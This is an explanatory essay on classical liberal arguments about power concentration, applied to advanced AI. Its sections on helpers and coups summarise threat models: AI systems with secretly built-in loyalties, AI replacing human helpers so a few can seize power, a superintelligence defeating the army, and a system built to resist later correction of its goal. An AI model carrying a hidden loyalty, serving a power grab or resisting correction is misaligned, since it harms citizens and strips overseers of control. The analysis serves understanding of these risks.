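# Classical liberal arguments about concentration of power from advanced AI

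## What classical liberals fear about concentrated power

Classical liberalism is the political tradition that puts individual liberty first and protects it with limited government, the rule of law, private property and competition. Since the seventeenth century, its writers have argued that nobody should hold unlimited power over others, and most of them had kings, churches and parliaments in mind. Some classical liberals now think a company with a large enough lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could put itself beyond the reach of law and competitors. Others think it would be more dangerous for a government to take control of AI to prevent this, because governments already control the police and the army.

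Until about 1900 people called the tradition simply "liberalism", according to Mises Daily's *What Is Classical Liberalism?* (2006), a short libertarian definition. English speakers added "classical" after "liberal" came to mean someone who wants the state to intervene in markets to promote equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996, revised 2026) distinguishes two reasons the older liberals tied liberty to private property. The first is that owning and trading things is part of living as one sees fit. The second is that private property disperses power. Where many people own presses and meeting halls, a government that wants to silence somebody has to get past the owners. This second reason holds only while ownership stays dispersed.

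These fears don't make classical liberals hostile to law in general. According to the Libertarianism.org encyclopedia entry *Classical Liberalism*, liberals of every kind expect people to constrain one another unless laws limit their power to do so. The tradition runs from near-anarchists to people who accept taxes for schools and a modest social minimum, and most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century supported fire and safety rules, banking regulation and the licensing of professionals. Classical liberals therefore have no automatic objection to regulating AI, though they do object to a particular kind of power.

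### Arbitrary power and the means of limiting it

Arbitrary power is power that its holder can use at will, with no rules to bind him and no duty to answer to the people it affects. The English philosopher John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that no government can rightfully have it. People set up a government by handing over powers they already hold. Nobody holds arbitrary power over his own life, or over the life and property of anyone else, so nobody can hand it over. The government receives only a power to protect people, and it has to rule through published standing laws and known judges.

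Locke also argued, on practical grounds, that living under an arbitrary ruler is much worse than living without a government. Without a government, a person is exposed to the whims of 100,000 separate people but can resist any of them on roughly equal terms. An arbitrary ruler has the force of 100,000 people behind him, and his subjects have no reason to think his will is better than anyone else's. Locke worried less about assemblies whose members go home afterwards and live under the laws they have made than about permanent bodies and single rulers, who come to think that their interests differ from everyone else's.

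Locke thought a government could be limited and still strong, and he used an army as his example. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can have him hanged for deserting, yet neither may take a penny of the soldier's money. Their power to command is absolute, but it extends only as far as its purpose, which is the safety of the army and the country. Much of the argument about AI is about whether an authority can have the power to command a developer without being able to use that power for other ends. Locke shows that the idea is coherent, but he does not explain in this passage what stops a general who controls all the soldiers from taking the money anyway.

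In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu argued from experience that people with power tend to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, and that only another power can check them. He divided government into making laws, executing them and judging cases, and described the dangers of giving any two of these powers to the same people. Rulers who both make and execute the laws can write tyrannical ones for their own use. A judge who also makes laws has arbitrary control over people's lives, and one who also holds executive power can oppress them directly.

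Montesquieu did not think separate offices were enough to divide power. In Venice, three different bodies held the three powers, but he considered them almost a single power because all their members came from the same nobility. He also did not judge a government by its number of rulers. As Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* explains, his monarch and his despot both rule alone, but the monarch follows fixed laws while the despot follows his own whims. Montesquieu wanted a government under which "one man need not be afraid of another".

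James Madison, later president of the United States, turned these ideas into an argument for a particular constitution. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging Americans to ratify it, Madison wrote that a government must first be strong enough to control the governed and then be made to control itself. He relied mainly on elections for the second task, but he also wanted each branch of government to have legal means of resisting the others. The people in each branch would need personal motives for using those means, so that one official's ambition would hold back another's. He warned that judges whose pay depends on the legislature are independent in name only. Madison added that people set rival interests against each other throughout human affairs, "private as well as public", which raises the question of whether the method works on companies.

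Madison's other famous essay, *The Federalist 10* (1787), is about groups outside government. Madison defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the good of the community. Removing the causes of faction would require abolishing liberty or giving everybody the same opinions, so a constitution has to control the effects. Madison relied on the size of a large republic to restrain an oppressive majority. There are so many interests in a large republic that most people will rarely share a motive to oppress the rest, and if they do, they will find it hard to act together. He relied on the vote to restrain a minority, which can obstruct the government and disturb the country but will lose to the majority at the polls. The argument about minorities is the weakest part of the essay when applied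 to AI, because it doesn't cover a small group that can get its way without winning votes.

In 1887, Lord Acton and Mandell Creighton, a fellow historian, quarreled privately about how to judge popes. Creighton had asked readers not to look down on people in authority from a pinnacle of moral rectitude. Acton replied on 5 April, in a letter now in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, that any presumption should run against the holders of power and should grow with their power, since "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". That sentence became the best known in the classical liberal tradition. Acton was writing about how to judge the dead, and he offered examples such as Elizabeth I and William III, not a proof. In the next sentence, which gets less attention, he wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they exercise "influence and not ...". According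 to an essay in VQR, Acton saw the state as the chief threat to liberty and counted on churches and other independent bodies to limit it. But the suspicion in his letter applies to anyone with power, whether or not they hold public office.

### Whom the neighbouring traditions fear most

Libertarians hold the views closest to those of classical liberals, and some definitions place them at one end of the classical liberal range. They fear the state above all, because it can tax and imprison people who never agreed to deal with it. A company without state backing has to find willing customers. Many libertarians therefore tolerate market power, meaning a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals, and expect it to fade unless a government protects it.

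Progressive antitrust thinkers worry first about the power of large corporations. Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, attacked what he called the curse of bigness, and Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, revived much of his approach. They hold that a giant company can threaten self-government even when its prices are low, and they want public officials to break it up or restrain it. A classical liberal can agree with much of this criticism and still worry about how much discretion these remedies give officials.

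Neo-republicans such as the philosopher Philip Pettit fear domination, which is subjection to someone's arbitrary power, no matter who holds it or whether they use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a slave whose master happens to be kind and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, this slave is fairly free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. Neo-republicans think this is wrong, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, arguing that a power that can compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last. By contrast, Locke's general may not take even the first penny.

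Some critics reply that non-domination is only an obscure name for being secure against interference. Pettit answers that there are different ways of being secure. One can hope for a kinder master or take away some of the master's power, and he argues that only the second makes anyone freer. People who accept this answer will not treat the good character of a powerful employer or AI company as a substitute for limits on what it can do.

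The ordoliberals, a group of German economists and lawyers who began writing in the 1930s, were centrally concerned with limiting both state and private power, according to *Power Economics*, The Daily Economy's review of Raphaël Fèvre's history of the group. Walter Eucken, their leading economist, argued in *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation* (1949) that nineteenth-century governments had protected freedom of contract and then let businesses use it to destroy competition. He thought modern suppliers, employers and unions would rather agree on prices than compete, just as three bakers in a medieval town would. Cartels made consumers and smaller dealers dependent on them, so private power threatened the freedom that the law was supposed to guarantee. The cartels then gained influence over trade policy and legislation and used it to strengthen their position, which gave them more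 influence.

Eucken thought state ownership was no remedy, because it merges economic with political power and gives the people who should supervise the monopoly an interest in its profits. His example was the German state railway, which the government shielded from competition from cars. Putting workers' representatives on the boards of coal monopolies had failed for a similar reason, since the representatives accepted higher prices in return for higher wages. Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office, subject only to the law and outside the economics ministry, which would dissolve the monopolies it could and make the rest behave as if they had competitors. He admitted that such supervision fails where monopolies already dominate the economy, because their political influence is too strong. The office therefore has to act before private power has grown large, which is difficult in a fast-moving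 industry.

Classical liberals never agreed about private monopoly. In *A Positive Program for Laissez Faire* (1934), the University of Chicago economist Henry Simons called monopoly in all its forms the great enemy of democracy and proposed legal limits on the size of corporations. Where competition could not work, as with railways and utilities, Simons preferred outright state ownership to regulation, having watched regulation in America. Eucken cited Simons's work with approval but favoured regulation, because he had watched the German state railway. Milton Friedman, who taught in Simons's department a generation later, wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that when technology makes a monopoly unavoidable, the choice is between private monopoly, public monopoly and public regulation, and all three are bad. He reluctantly concluded that private monopoly might be the least of the evils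 if it was tolerable.

Friedman preferred private monopoly to state monopoly or regulation because he thought private monopolies lose their position more easily. American railways lost their hold when lorries arrived, but the commission Congress had created to regulate the railways survived and began protecting them from the lorries. The argument therefore depends on contestability, meaning how easily a leader can lose its position to a rival or a newcomer. Friedman acknowledged that he would have had little confidence in his conclusion in a static society. Whether a lead in AI tends to shrink, as the railways' did, or to grow is a factual question, and a follower of Friedman who came to believe that it tends to grow would have to reconsider the preference for private monopoly.

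### The problem that AI poses

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running calculations over huge amounts of data to adjust these numbers until it performs well. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A developer can keep the weights on computers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to refuse a customer or change the terms. It can also release a model with open weights, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify, but it cannot then recall the copies. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models, or the amount of calculation they perform. Large data centres are expensive and use a great deal of electricity,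 so a government can find them far more easily than it can find a copied file.

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* (2026) argues that advanced AI should trouble classical liberals in particular. Free-market liberals ask governments to leave industry alone because they fear tyranny, but many people in the AI industry believe they are building something that could rule the world. The essay traces that belief to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it overcome all opposition. The project could then establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

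One can state the problem without assuming anything quite so extreme:

1. Advanced AI may enable whoever commands it to harm or dominate other people on a scale that they cannot resist.
2. Those people have good reason to want someone to control who builds such systems and how they use them.
3. Control needs a controller, who can inspect a frontier developer, forbid it to do things and enforce the order.
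4. A controller strong enough to do this to the most powerful developer is itself a concentration of power, and could take the AI for its own purposes.
5. So leaving the developer alone and controlling it can both end in arbitrary power.

Madison wrote in Federalist No. 51 that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Advanced AI gives a new reason to strengthen the government, but it also creates a new danger that the government will escape control.

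Dean Ball, a self-described classical liberal who advised the Trump administration on AI and wrote its AI Action Plan, doubts the strong form of the first premise. He told Compact that he does not expect a singleton. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted and in the end for the better, though a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it. If he is right, the case for a very strong controller is much weaker, but it still has some force, because a company could escape one country's courts and competitors with far less power than it would need to dominate the world. Ball opposes nearly all AI regulation, but he calls the state a "tragic necessity" and has argued for guardrails against catastrophic risks.

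The third premise assumes that control means a single controller, and Madison would have objected that several bodies could share the job and watch one another. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with separated powers and federalism spread over four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and the most capable AI systems themselves. The paper claims that these systems already shape decisions on the scale of an institution, without claiming that they are persons. But Madison required each department to have "a will of its own", and a system that its developer can retrain at any time does not meet that requirement. For the purpose of checks and balances, it counts as part of the developer's power. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy that can still distribute power, and the argument gives reasons to doubt that it would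 keep that ability.

The fourth premise is too strong if it means that every powerful controller must be arbitrary, since Locke's general has immense but limited authority. But someone independent of the person being limited must enforce the limit. Madison considered the alternative, a guardian above society who protects the weak, and called it "a precarious security" because such a guardian may side with the oppressors or turn on everybody.

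To address the classical liberal concern, an institution would have to withstand an abusive government, a dominant developer, and the two acting together. The joint case needs separate attention because a Madisonian would otherwise count on rivalry between the two to keep each in check. Eucken described cartels that closed markets with the state's help. If a ministry relied on a developer's models and the developer relied on the ministry's contracts, each would have a reason to stop checking the other.

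## Why rulers need willing helpers, and what changes when AI replaces them

Locke did not say what stops a general who commands all the soldiers from taking their money. Part of the answer is that the soldiers may refuse to take it from one another. Orders throughout a government likewise depend on people willing to carry them out. If a court orders a president to release a prisoner, somebody has to unlock the cell, and a president who defies the court needs guards who will keep it locked. The divided powers that Montesquieu and Madison recommended depend on people such as these soldiers and guards, who can refuse to help a ruler who breaks the rules, but advanced AI may be able to do their jobs.

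### The ruler's dependence on other people

Étienne de La Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote around 1552 as a law student, asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". He thought a chain of people who profit from the tyrant keeps him in place, and that the guards at the palace gate are mostly for show. Five or six people have direct access to him, six hundred profit under them, and the six hundred put six thousand more in charge of provinces and finances. In the end, the chain ties millions to the tyrant. La Boétie's remedy was for people to stop serving the tyrant, who would then fall without anyone having to fight him.

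Nearly two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume generalized the idea in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that the governed always have more force than their governors, so governors have only opinion to support them. He meant people's beliefs that the government is useful to them, that it has a right to rule and that property rights deserve respect. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the mamluks, the soldiers who controlled those subjects for him, "like men, by their opinion".

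Hume also thought a ruler could not rely on fear alone, because one man's bodily strength does not reach far. Anybody who fears a tyrant really fears the people who would carry out his orders, and those people must have some reason to obey other than fear of the tyrant's own strength. This argument assumes that a ruler can extend his force only through other people, which was true in 1741 but would no longer be true if machines acted on his command.

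Neither writer shows that tyranny is rare. La Boétie wrote because people so often obey tyrants, and he described how a despot uses some of his subjects to subdue others, as a woodcutter splits a log with a wedge of the same wood. The possibility of refusal matters even when nobody refuses, because a ruler who doubts that the troops will fire on a crowd may never give the order.

Rulers need money and skilled work as well as obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that this need helped produce responsive government. States that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, and they can question orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

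### The argument about AI

The argument that AI could remove this check runs as follows:

1. Nobody can rule a country alone. A ruler needs soldiers, officials, taxpayers and workers.
2. These people can refuse, and rulers hold back partly because they know it.
3. AI will become able to do most of what these people do for a ruler.
4. Developers can build AI that obeys whoever controls it, and a few people could hold that control.
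5. So those few people could rule without everyone else's cooperation, and refusal would no longer restrain them.

AI may be less obedient than this argument assumes. If developers fail to make it obedient, a ruler who replaces people with AI still could not rely on orders being carried out, though citizens would not regain their influence. Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore part of the check that human helpers provided, as long as nobody retrained the models.

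A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the number of helpers can matter. Suppose that a plot to seize power needs N people, that any one of them can stop it by refusing, and that each complies with probability 0.99 whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99^N, which is about 0.004% with 1,000 helpers, 37% with 100, and 90% with 10. Needing fewer people raises this chance even though each person is no more likely to comply.

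Assuming that people decide independently exaggerates the protection that large numbers give. Soldiers watch one another, and most would rather not be the only one to mutiny. If all 1,000 based their decision on the same thing, such as whether they expected the plot to succeed, they would comply or refuse together, and the whole group would comply 99% of the time. In real cases, the chance that everyone complies lies somewhere between 0.004% and 99%, and plotters try to raise it by lying about their orders or claiming that everyone else has already agreed. But a few visible refusals can persuade thousands of others to refuse.

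The calculation also assumes that the plotters cannot replace anyone. If they could do without as many as 20 of the 1,000 helpers, whichever ones refused, they would succeed more than 99% of the time even if each helper decided independently, because on average only ten would refuse. Needing many helpers therefore protects the public only if refusals spread or are hard to work around.

If copies of one AI model replaced 990 of the helpers, the number of independent chances of refusal they provided would be closer to one than to 990, because copies have the same weights and will usually respond to the same order in the same way. The ten remaining people would matter more. A ruler would choose them for their loyalty, but La Boétie noted that most dictators of earlier times were killed by their closest favourites. Replacing the army with AI does not remove this danger to the ruler, but it does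 give the next tyrant an equally obedient army.

### Seizing power and losing it gradually

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper describes three ways the check could fail quickly. First, the head of a government or company could replace staff who are loyal to the law or the institution with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Second, somebody inside a developer could secretly build a loyalty into its models, and ministries and armies could then adopt them, believing that they control the models. Third, a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and gain abilities in strategy, weapons development or persuasion that nobody else could match.

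A head of state is best placed to install openly loyal AI systems, and a developer is best placed to build in a hidden loyalty. Either could monopolise access to advanced AI, or they could do it together, with the developer supplying obedient systems and the state supplying legal authority. Many coups fail because some of the armed forces stay loyal to the government. Plotters with their own AI workforce would depend much less on what existing officers choose to do.

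Speed makes this worse, because a group with a temporary lead is most dangerous before others catch up or change the rules. Davidson has since estimated around a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years, in which AI would compress decades of technological progress into a few years. He added, in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that political institutions have no serious strategy for it.

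The LessWrong essay *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would by default produce a worldwide dictatorship, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted and a democracy built it. Suppose that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first ASI, and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats it. Congress can pass a law ordering DARPA to hand over control, but it has even less means of enforcing its order than the president does.

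The essay allows for two ways to avoid this outcome. One is slow progress, provided that control of AI is widely distributed at every stage and that no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one. The other is an ASI that protects liberal democracy against its own controllers. The essay points out that such a system would have to resist later changes to this goal, so nobody could correct a mistake in it. *All Watched Over* (2026), which an AI safety researcher wrote after a discussion with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejects the idea on the principle that a model's good personality is no substitute for the democratic process. Pettit's objection to the kind master also applies to such a system.

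One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that Robert Oppenheimer did not take over the United States after building the atomic bomb. But a bomb cannot collect taxes or patrol a street, so the people who controlled it needed as many helpers as before. Another objection was that officials would notice a project approaching such power and take control of it first. They might, but the government would then hold that power, and the thesis applies to any controller. A better objection is that there may be many ASIs. The essay's argument depends on one controller gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everybody else, which is far from certain.

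The dependence argument holds despite this objection because it applies even without a world dictator. Ten governments could be too evenly matched to conquer one another even if none of them needed its own citizens any longer. Their rivalry would protect the rulers from one another but might not help their citizens. Citizens could still benefit from this rivalry if they were free to leave and other governments wanted them, but a government that did not need their work would have less reason to want them.

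Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to a similar result, without anyone seizing power. They argue that people keep institutions working for them both through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and because institutions cannot run without them. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose customers to one that did not, and a government that kept them in charge would fear falling behind its rivals.

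Kulveit and colleagues expect that the state could seem to improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws meant. Tax revenue would come from AI profits, and automated security forces could stop a protest before it became a threat. The government would then face few consequences for removing a civil liberty. These changes would also be harder to correct, because companies that profited from replacing people could spend those profits on influencing law and public opinion.

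This is harder for classical liberals to criticize than a coup. A coup breaks the law, so soldiers and judges know what they have to resist. When a company buys a better tool or a ministry saves money, every transaction may be voluntary and every decision lawful, so a classical liberal looking for a violation of rights may not find one. Madison's concern with the balance of power is more useful because it focuses on what people can still do if a government turns against them.

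Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People would interpret what was happening and organise against it, perhaps long before AI could replace them. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when people had lost little and might see no reason to resist.

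*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets a useful standard for all these scenarios. Concentrated power alone does not establish that disempowerment would be permanent, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The dependence argument gives a reason why strikes, mutinies and tax revolts would fail. But a vote keeps its legal force even if the voter's labour is worthless, so to explain why elections and courts would fail, the argument must also address who would make a government obey them.

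### Watchdogs and the people AI does not replace

AI could also help the people who watch governments. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, compares AI with the printing press, which made information easier to get and helped people demand better government. It cites Snyder and Strömberg's research on American newspapers, in which heavier coverage of politicians led to better-informed voters and harder-working legislators. An AI delegate could do much more than a newspaper, such as follow every meeting of a school board, tell a parent which decisions affected her, file comments on proposed regulations and track how her representatives behaved between elections.

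The essay's author admits that citizens do not own these delegates. The company that runs an agent could change its behaviour at any time, even when someone has asked the agent to lodge a complaint against that company. Agents are also easy to fool. In one of the author's experiments, an AI system gave sensible advice on shareholder votes, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse that advice.

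Even an excellent watchdog only supplies information. Evidence that a minister has broken the law is useful because voters, judges or police officers can act on it, and the minister needs the cooperation of at least some of them. AI watchdogs could therefore strengthen refusal while it still works, for example by showing soldiers that an order is illegal or that many of their colleagues object, but they would not replace the soldiers' ability to refuse.

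AI could give defenders more than information. If courts, legislatures and private groups had AI systems as capable as the government's, a plotter would face opposition that did not depend on people's labour. This is the best version of the reply, but it depends on how control of AI is distributed. It fails if a few people control all the capable systems or can switch off everyone else's.

Automation will also be partial for some time. People still build power lines, run ports and repair data centres, and a ruler who needs them must take some account of them. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not create governments that lasted. If a plot still needs 100 helpers, the chance that all of them comply is 37% by the earlier calculation, which is far better for the public than 90%.

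But a ruler doesn't need to automate every job to weaken this check, because some workers can refuse only because soldiers or police won't force them to comply. A farmer who withholds grain, for example, relies on soldiers' reluctance to take it. Once machines can do the soldiers' work, the ruler may still need the farmer but can force him to work. The number of jobs AI replaces is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Automating police, military and surveillance jobs would weaken the check much more than automating the same number of office and factory jobs, and could do so while most people were still employed.

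### Whether democracy can bind the powerful without the threat of revolt

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that markets and democracy can cope with all this. They rely partly on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who treat democracy as a commitment device, a way for people to make promises they could not otherwise be trusted to keep.

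In the model, a rich elite controls taxation, and the poor can revolt at the cost of destroying much of the country's wealth. When a revolt looks likely to succeed, the elite would rather share its money than risk losing everything. But everyone knows that the elite will want to stop paying once the danger passes. Suppose, for example, that a revolt is feasible in one year out of ten. If the elite promises ten years of payments, the poor can expect to receive only about one, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves this problem because the median voter then sets taxes every year, including the nine in which the elite has no revolt to fear, and taking the vote away would require broad consent or a coup.

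The arrangement can therefore survive a temporary fall in the risk of revolt, as intended. Goldstein and Salib accept that if the risk fell permanently to zero, elites would have no special incentive to agree to redistribution, but they doubt that this will happen. Technology may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state, and AI agents with their own goals might come into conflict with leaders and demand a share of the wealth.

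Neither possibility would reassure a classical liberal much. If each citizen could destroy a city, the government would worry about its citizens, but it would also have a strong reason to watch all of them. AI agents that bargained with a ruler would do so for themselves, and they might accept terms that left humans out.

Existing democracies already have the vote, but they need to stop anyone from taking it away. In the model, the main threat is a coup, and coups have been difficult partly because they need so many helpers. The machines that made revolt hopeless could also carry out a coup. Democracy would then lose both the threat of revolt that led elites to grant the vote and the need for helpers that helped protect it. It could survive only if something else made a coup difficult, such as dividing control of the AI among people who distrust one another.

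Goldstein and Salib give a related answer to fears that AI could lock in one set of rulers or values for good. They argue that lock-in would require a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, which no institution in history has had. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent it. However, the historical record is weaker evidence than it seems, because every institution so far has needed large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces those people, the argument goes, an institution could gain such power, so the fact that none has done so before doesn't count against the argument.

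Kulveit and colleagues are more persuasive about money. They compare a state that lives on AI profits with a rentier state, such as an oil monarchy, which can ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. The paper's claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is an exaggeration. Rulers with oil money can afford to be generous, and the main problem for their subjects is having little power to demand it.

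Goldstein and Salib reply that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work the comparison draws on, was describing countries that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. In these countries, the state typically owns the oil. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would need them to pay their taxes, and they could threaten to stop production. Norway has great oil wealth, but its government is responsive because its leaders still depend on voters, and on private companies to extract the oil. So whether the comparison with oil states holds depends on who owns the AI, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about that.

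The reply is strongest when ownership is widespread. Goldstein and Salib argue that if one private company owned all the AI, voters could easily expropriate it or regulate it heavily, and a majority would have good reason to. This assumes that the government could still enforce the majority's decision against the company that supplied its AI. Hume observed that people who hold a large share of a country's property and even a small share of its power can gradually extend their power until it matches their property. If expropriation succeeded, the state would own the productive asset, as the oil monarchies do.

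Timing may matter more than the exact form of the tax. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives are feasible only if people make them beforehand, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Such an agreement would still have to hold once that became clear. Broad ownership has an advantage over cash payments here, because a government can stop a payment, but owners who control part of the AI can withhold it. The government could still seize their share if it no longer needed anyone who would object.

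## Dispersed knowledge and central planning by AI

Rulers have needed people's knowledge as well as their obedience and labour. A government that wanted a rich country had to leave most decisions to farmers, merchants and engineers, because officials didn't know enough to make them. The economist Friedrich Hayek based the best-known economic argument for leaving decisions dispersed on this dependence, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). AI could weaken rulers' dependence on people's knowledge too.

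### Hayek's argument and Lange's computer

Hayek was taking part in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had opened it in 1920 by arguing that factories and machines would have no real market prices without private ownership, so a planner could not tell which uses of them were wasteful. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would start with any price, raise it if there was a shortage, and lower it if there was a surplus.

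Hayek thought that the mathematics behind such proposals took for granted the very knowledge a planner would lack. His argument runs as follows:

1. A productive economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty, as well as on scientific knowledge.
2. This knowledge changes daily, and millions of people each hold a small part of it.
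3. A central board would have to receive it as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality and so leave out details that matter.
4. The people on the spot should therefore make the decisions.
5. They also need to know how their decisions affect everyone else, and prices give them this information in a single number.

If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and tens of thousands of firms use less of it or switch to something else without being ordered to, though hardly any of them know about the mine. Hayek did not claim that prices coordinate these responses perfectly, and he accepted that a body of experts might be the best judge of scientific questions.

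The 1945 essay doesn't contain the word "tacit", though later writers often attach it to the essay. Time's *AI Changed Work Forever* defines tacit knowledge as what we know how to do but cannot explain, such as recognising a face. Hayek came closer to this idea in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that much of what people know is an ability to spot opportunities, which they could not fully describe to a government agency and can use only when prices show them what others want.

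In the lecture, Hayek also compared competition to a sports match, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner beforehand. He described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". Goldstein and Salib draw a bolder claim from the lecture, that some of this information may not exist until someone faces a price and makes a choice. A shopper may have no opinion about what a faster phone is worth to her until she sees one for $600.

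Lange returned to the dispute in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He wrote that if he were rewriting his 1936 reply, he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old computing device that worked slowly and caused booms and slumps. But he admitted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts against what consumers bought.

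Computers have since become far more powerful, and AI can read the invoices, emails and sensor records that a program of 1967 could not have used. Hayek conceded that an economy would produce more if someone could enter everything that anyone knew or could learn into a computer, but he denied that anyone could gather that knowledge. The Austrian-school economist Jesús Huerta de Soto argues in *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014) that economists who assume the information is already available treat socialism as an algebra problem and overlook how the planner would get the data, a problem that faster calculation does not solve.

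Lange observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets, and concluded that the state should direct long-term investment because current prices could not guide it. But his example also counts against planning, because a planner has no data on demand for a product that nobody has seen. Private investors lack that data too, but many of them can back different guesses with their own money, and those who guess wrong lose it.

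### Dividing chips between a hospital and a bank

An invented example shows what a planner would need to know. A city has 1,000 AI chips to divide between a hospital and a bank, and each asks for 700. The table shows how much each use is worth to the organisation that wants it.

| Use | Chips needed | Daily value per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: urgent scans | 300 | $50 |
| Hospital: re-analysing old records | 400 | $8 |
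| Bank: fraud checks | 400 | $30 |
| Bank: training a marketing model | 300 | $12 |

A planner who sees only the two requests might reasonably put patients first and give the hospital its 700 chips, leaving 300 for the bank. The chips would then produce $27,200 of value a day, and a quarter of the bank's fraud checks would stop so that the hospital could re-analyse old records. At a price of $10 a day per chip, the hospital would rent 300 and the bank 700, and the chips would produce $30,600 of value a day. If a factory fire then cut the supply to 700 chips and the price rose to $20, the bank would postpone its marketing model even if it hadn't heard about the fire, whereas the planner would have to ask everyone again to reallocate the chips.

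Anyone who had the table could match the market's result, so an AI planner's success would depend on how well it could fill the table in. Goldstein and Salib distinguish between aggregating information, which AI does increasingly well, and eliciting it from people. An AI planner could study logs of every job the hospital ran, but the logs would not show what the hospital would give up to run those jobs. If the planner allotted chips according to past use, the hospital would also have a reason to run more jobs. Having to pay $10 per chip gives the hospital's staff a reason to find out whether the old records can wait or an older computer could handle them, which perhaps nobody knows until they check.

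One objection is that prices reflect ability to pay as well as need. After the factory fire, a hospital that could afford only $5 a chip for urgent scans would lose all 700 remaining chips to the bank, which would use 300 of them for its marketing model. Goldstein and Salib favour redistributing money in such cases and letting people trade, which would allow the hospital to decide whether it needed chips more than nurses. In an epidemic, an order to hand over the chips might be quicker, and a classical liberal could accept such an order if the law limited its purpose and duration.

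Central planning and markets also distribute power differently. A planner who allots chips can withhold them from a bank to punish it for lending to the opposition, and may be able to present this as a judgment about need. A bank that can buy from several sellers is much harder to punish, although if there were only one seller, it could refuse to serve the bank just as a planner could.

### Whether AI could learn what people know

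Goldstein and Salib's distinction is part of a wider defence of "long-term liberalism", their term for markets under democratic government, even in a future with transformative AI and space colonies. They ask whether the assumptions behind the standard arguments for these institutions would still hold. They point out that Karl Marx correctly saw that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated capital, but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond. They value institutions that can correct mistakes, since voters need only notice that things are going badly, not know the best policy. They accept that these institutions may need radical changes, for example to cope with AI voters that anyone could copy.

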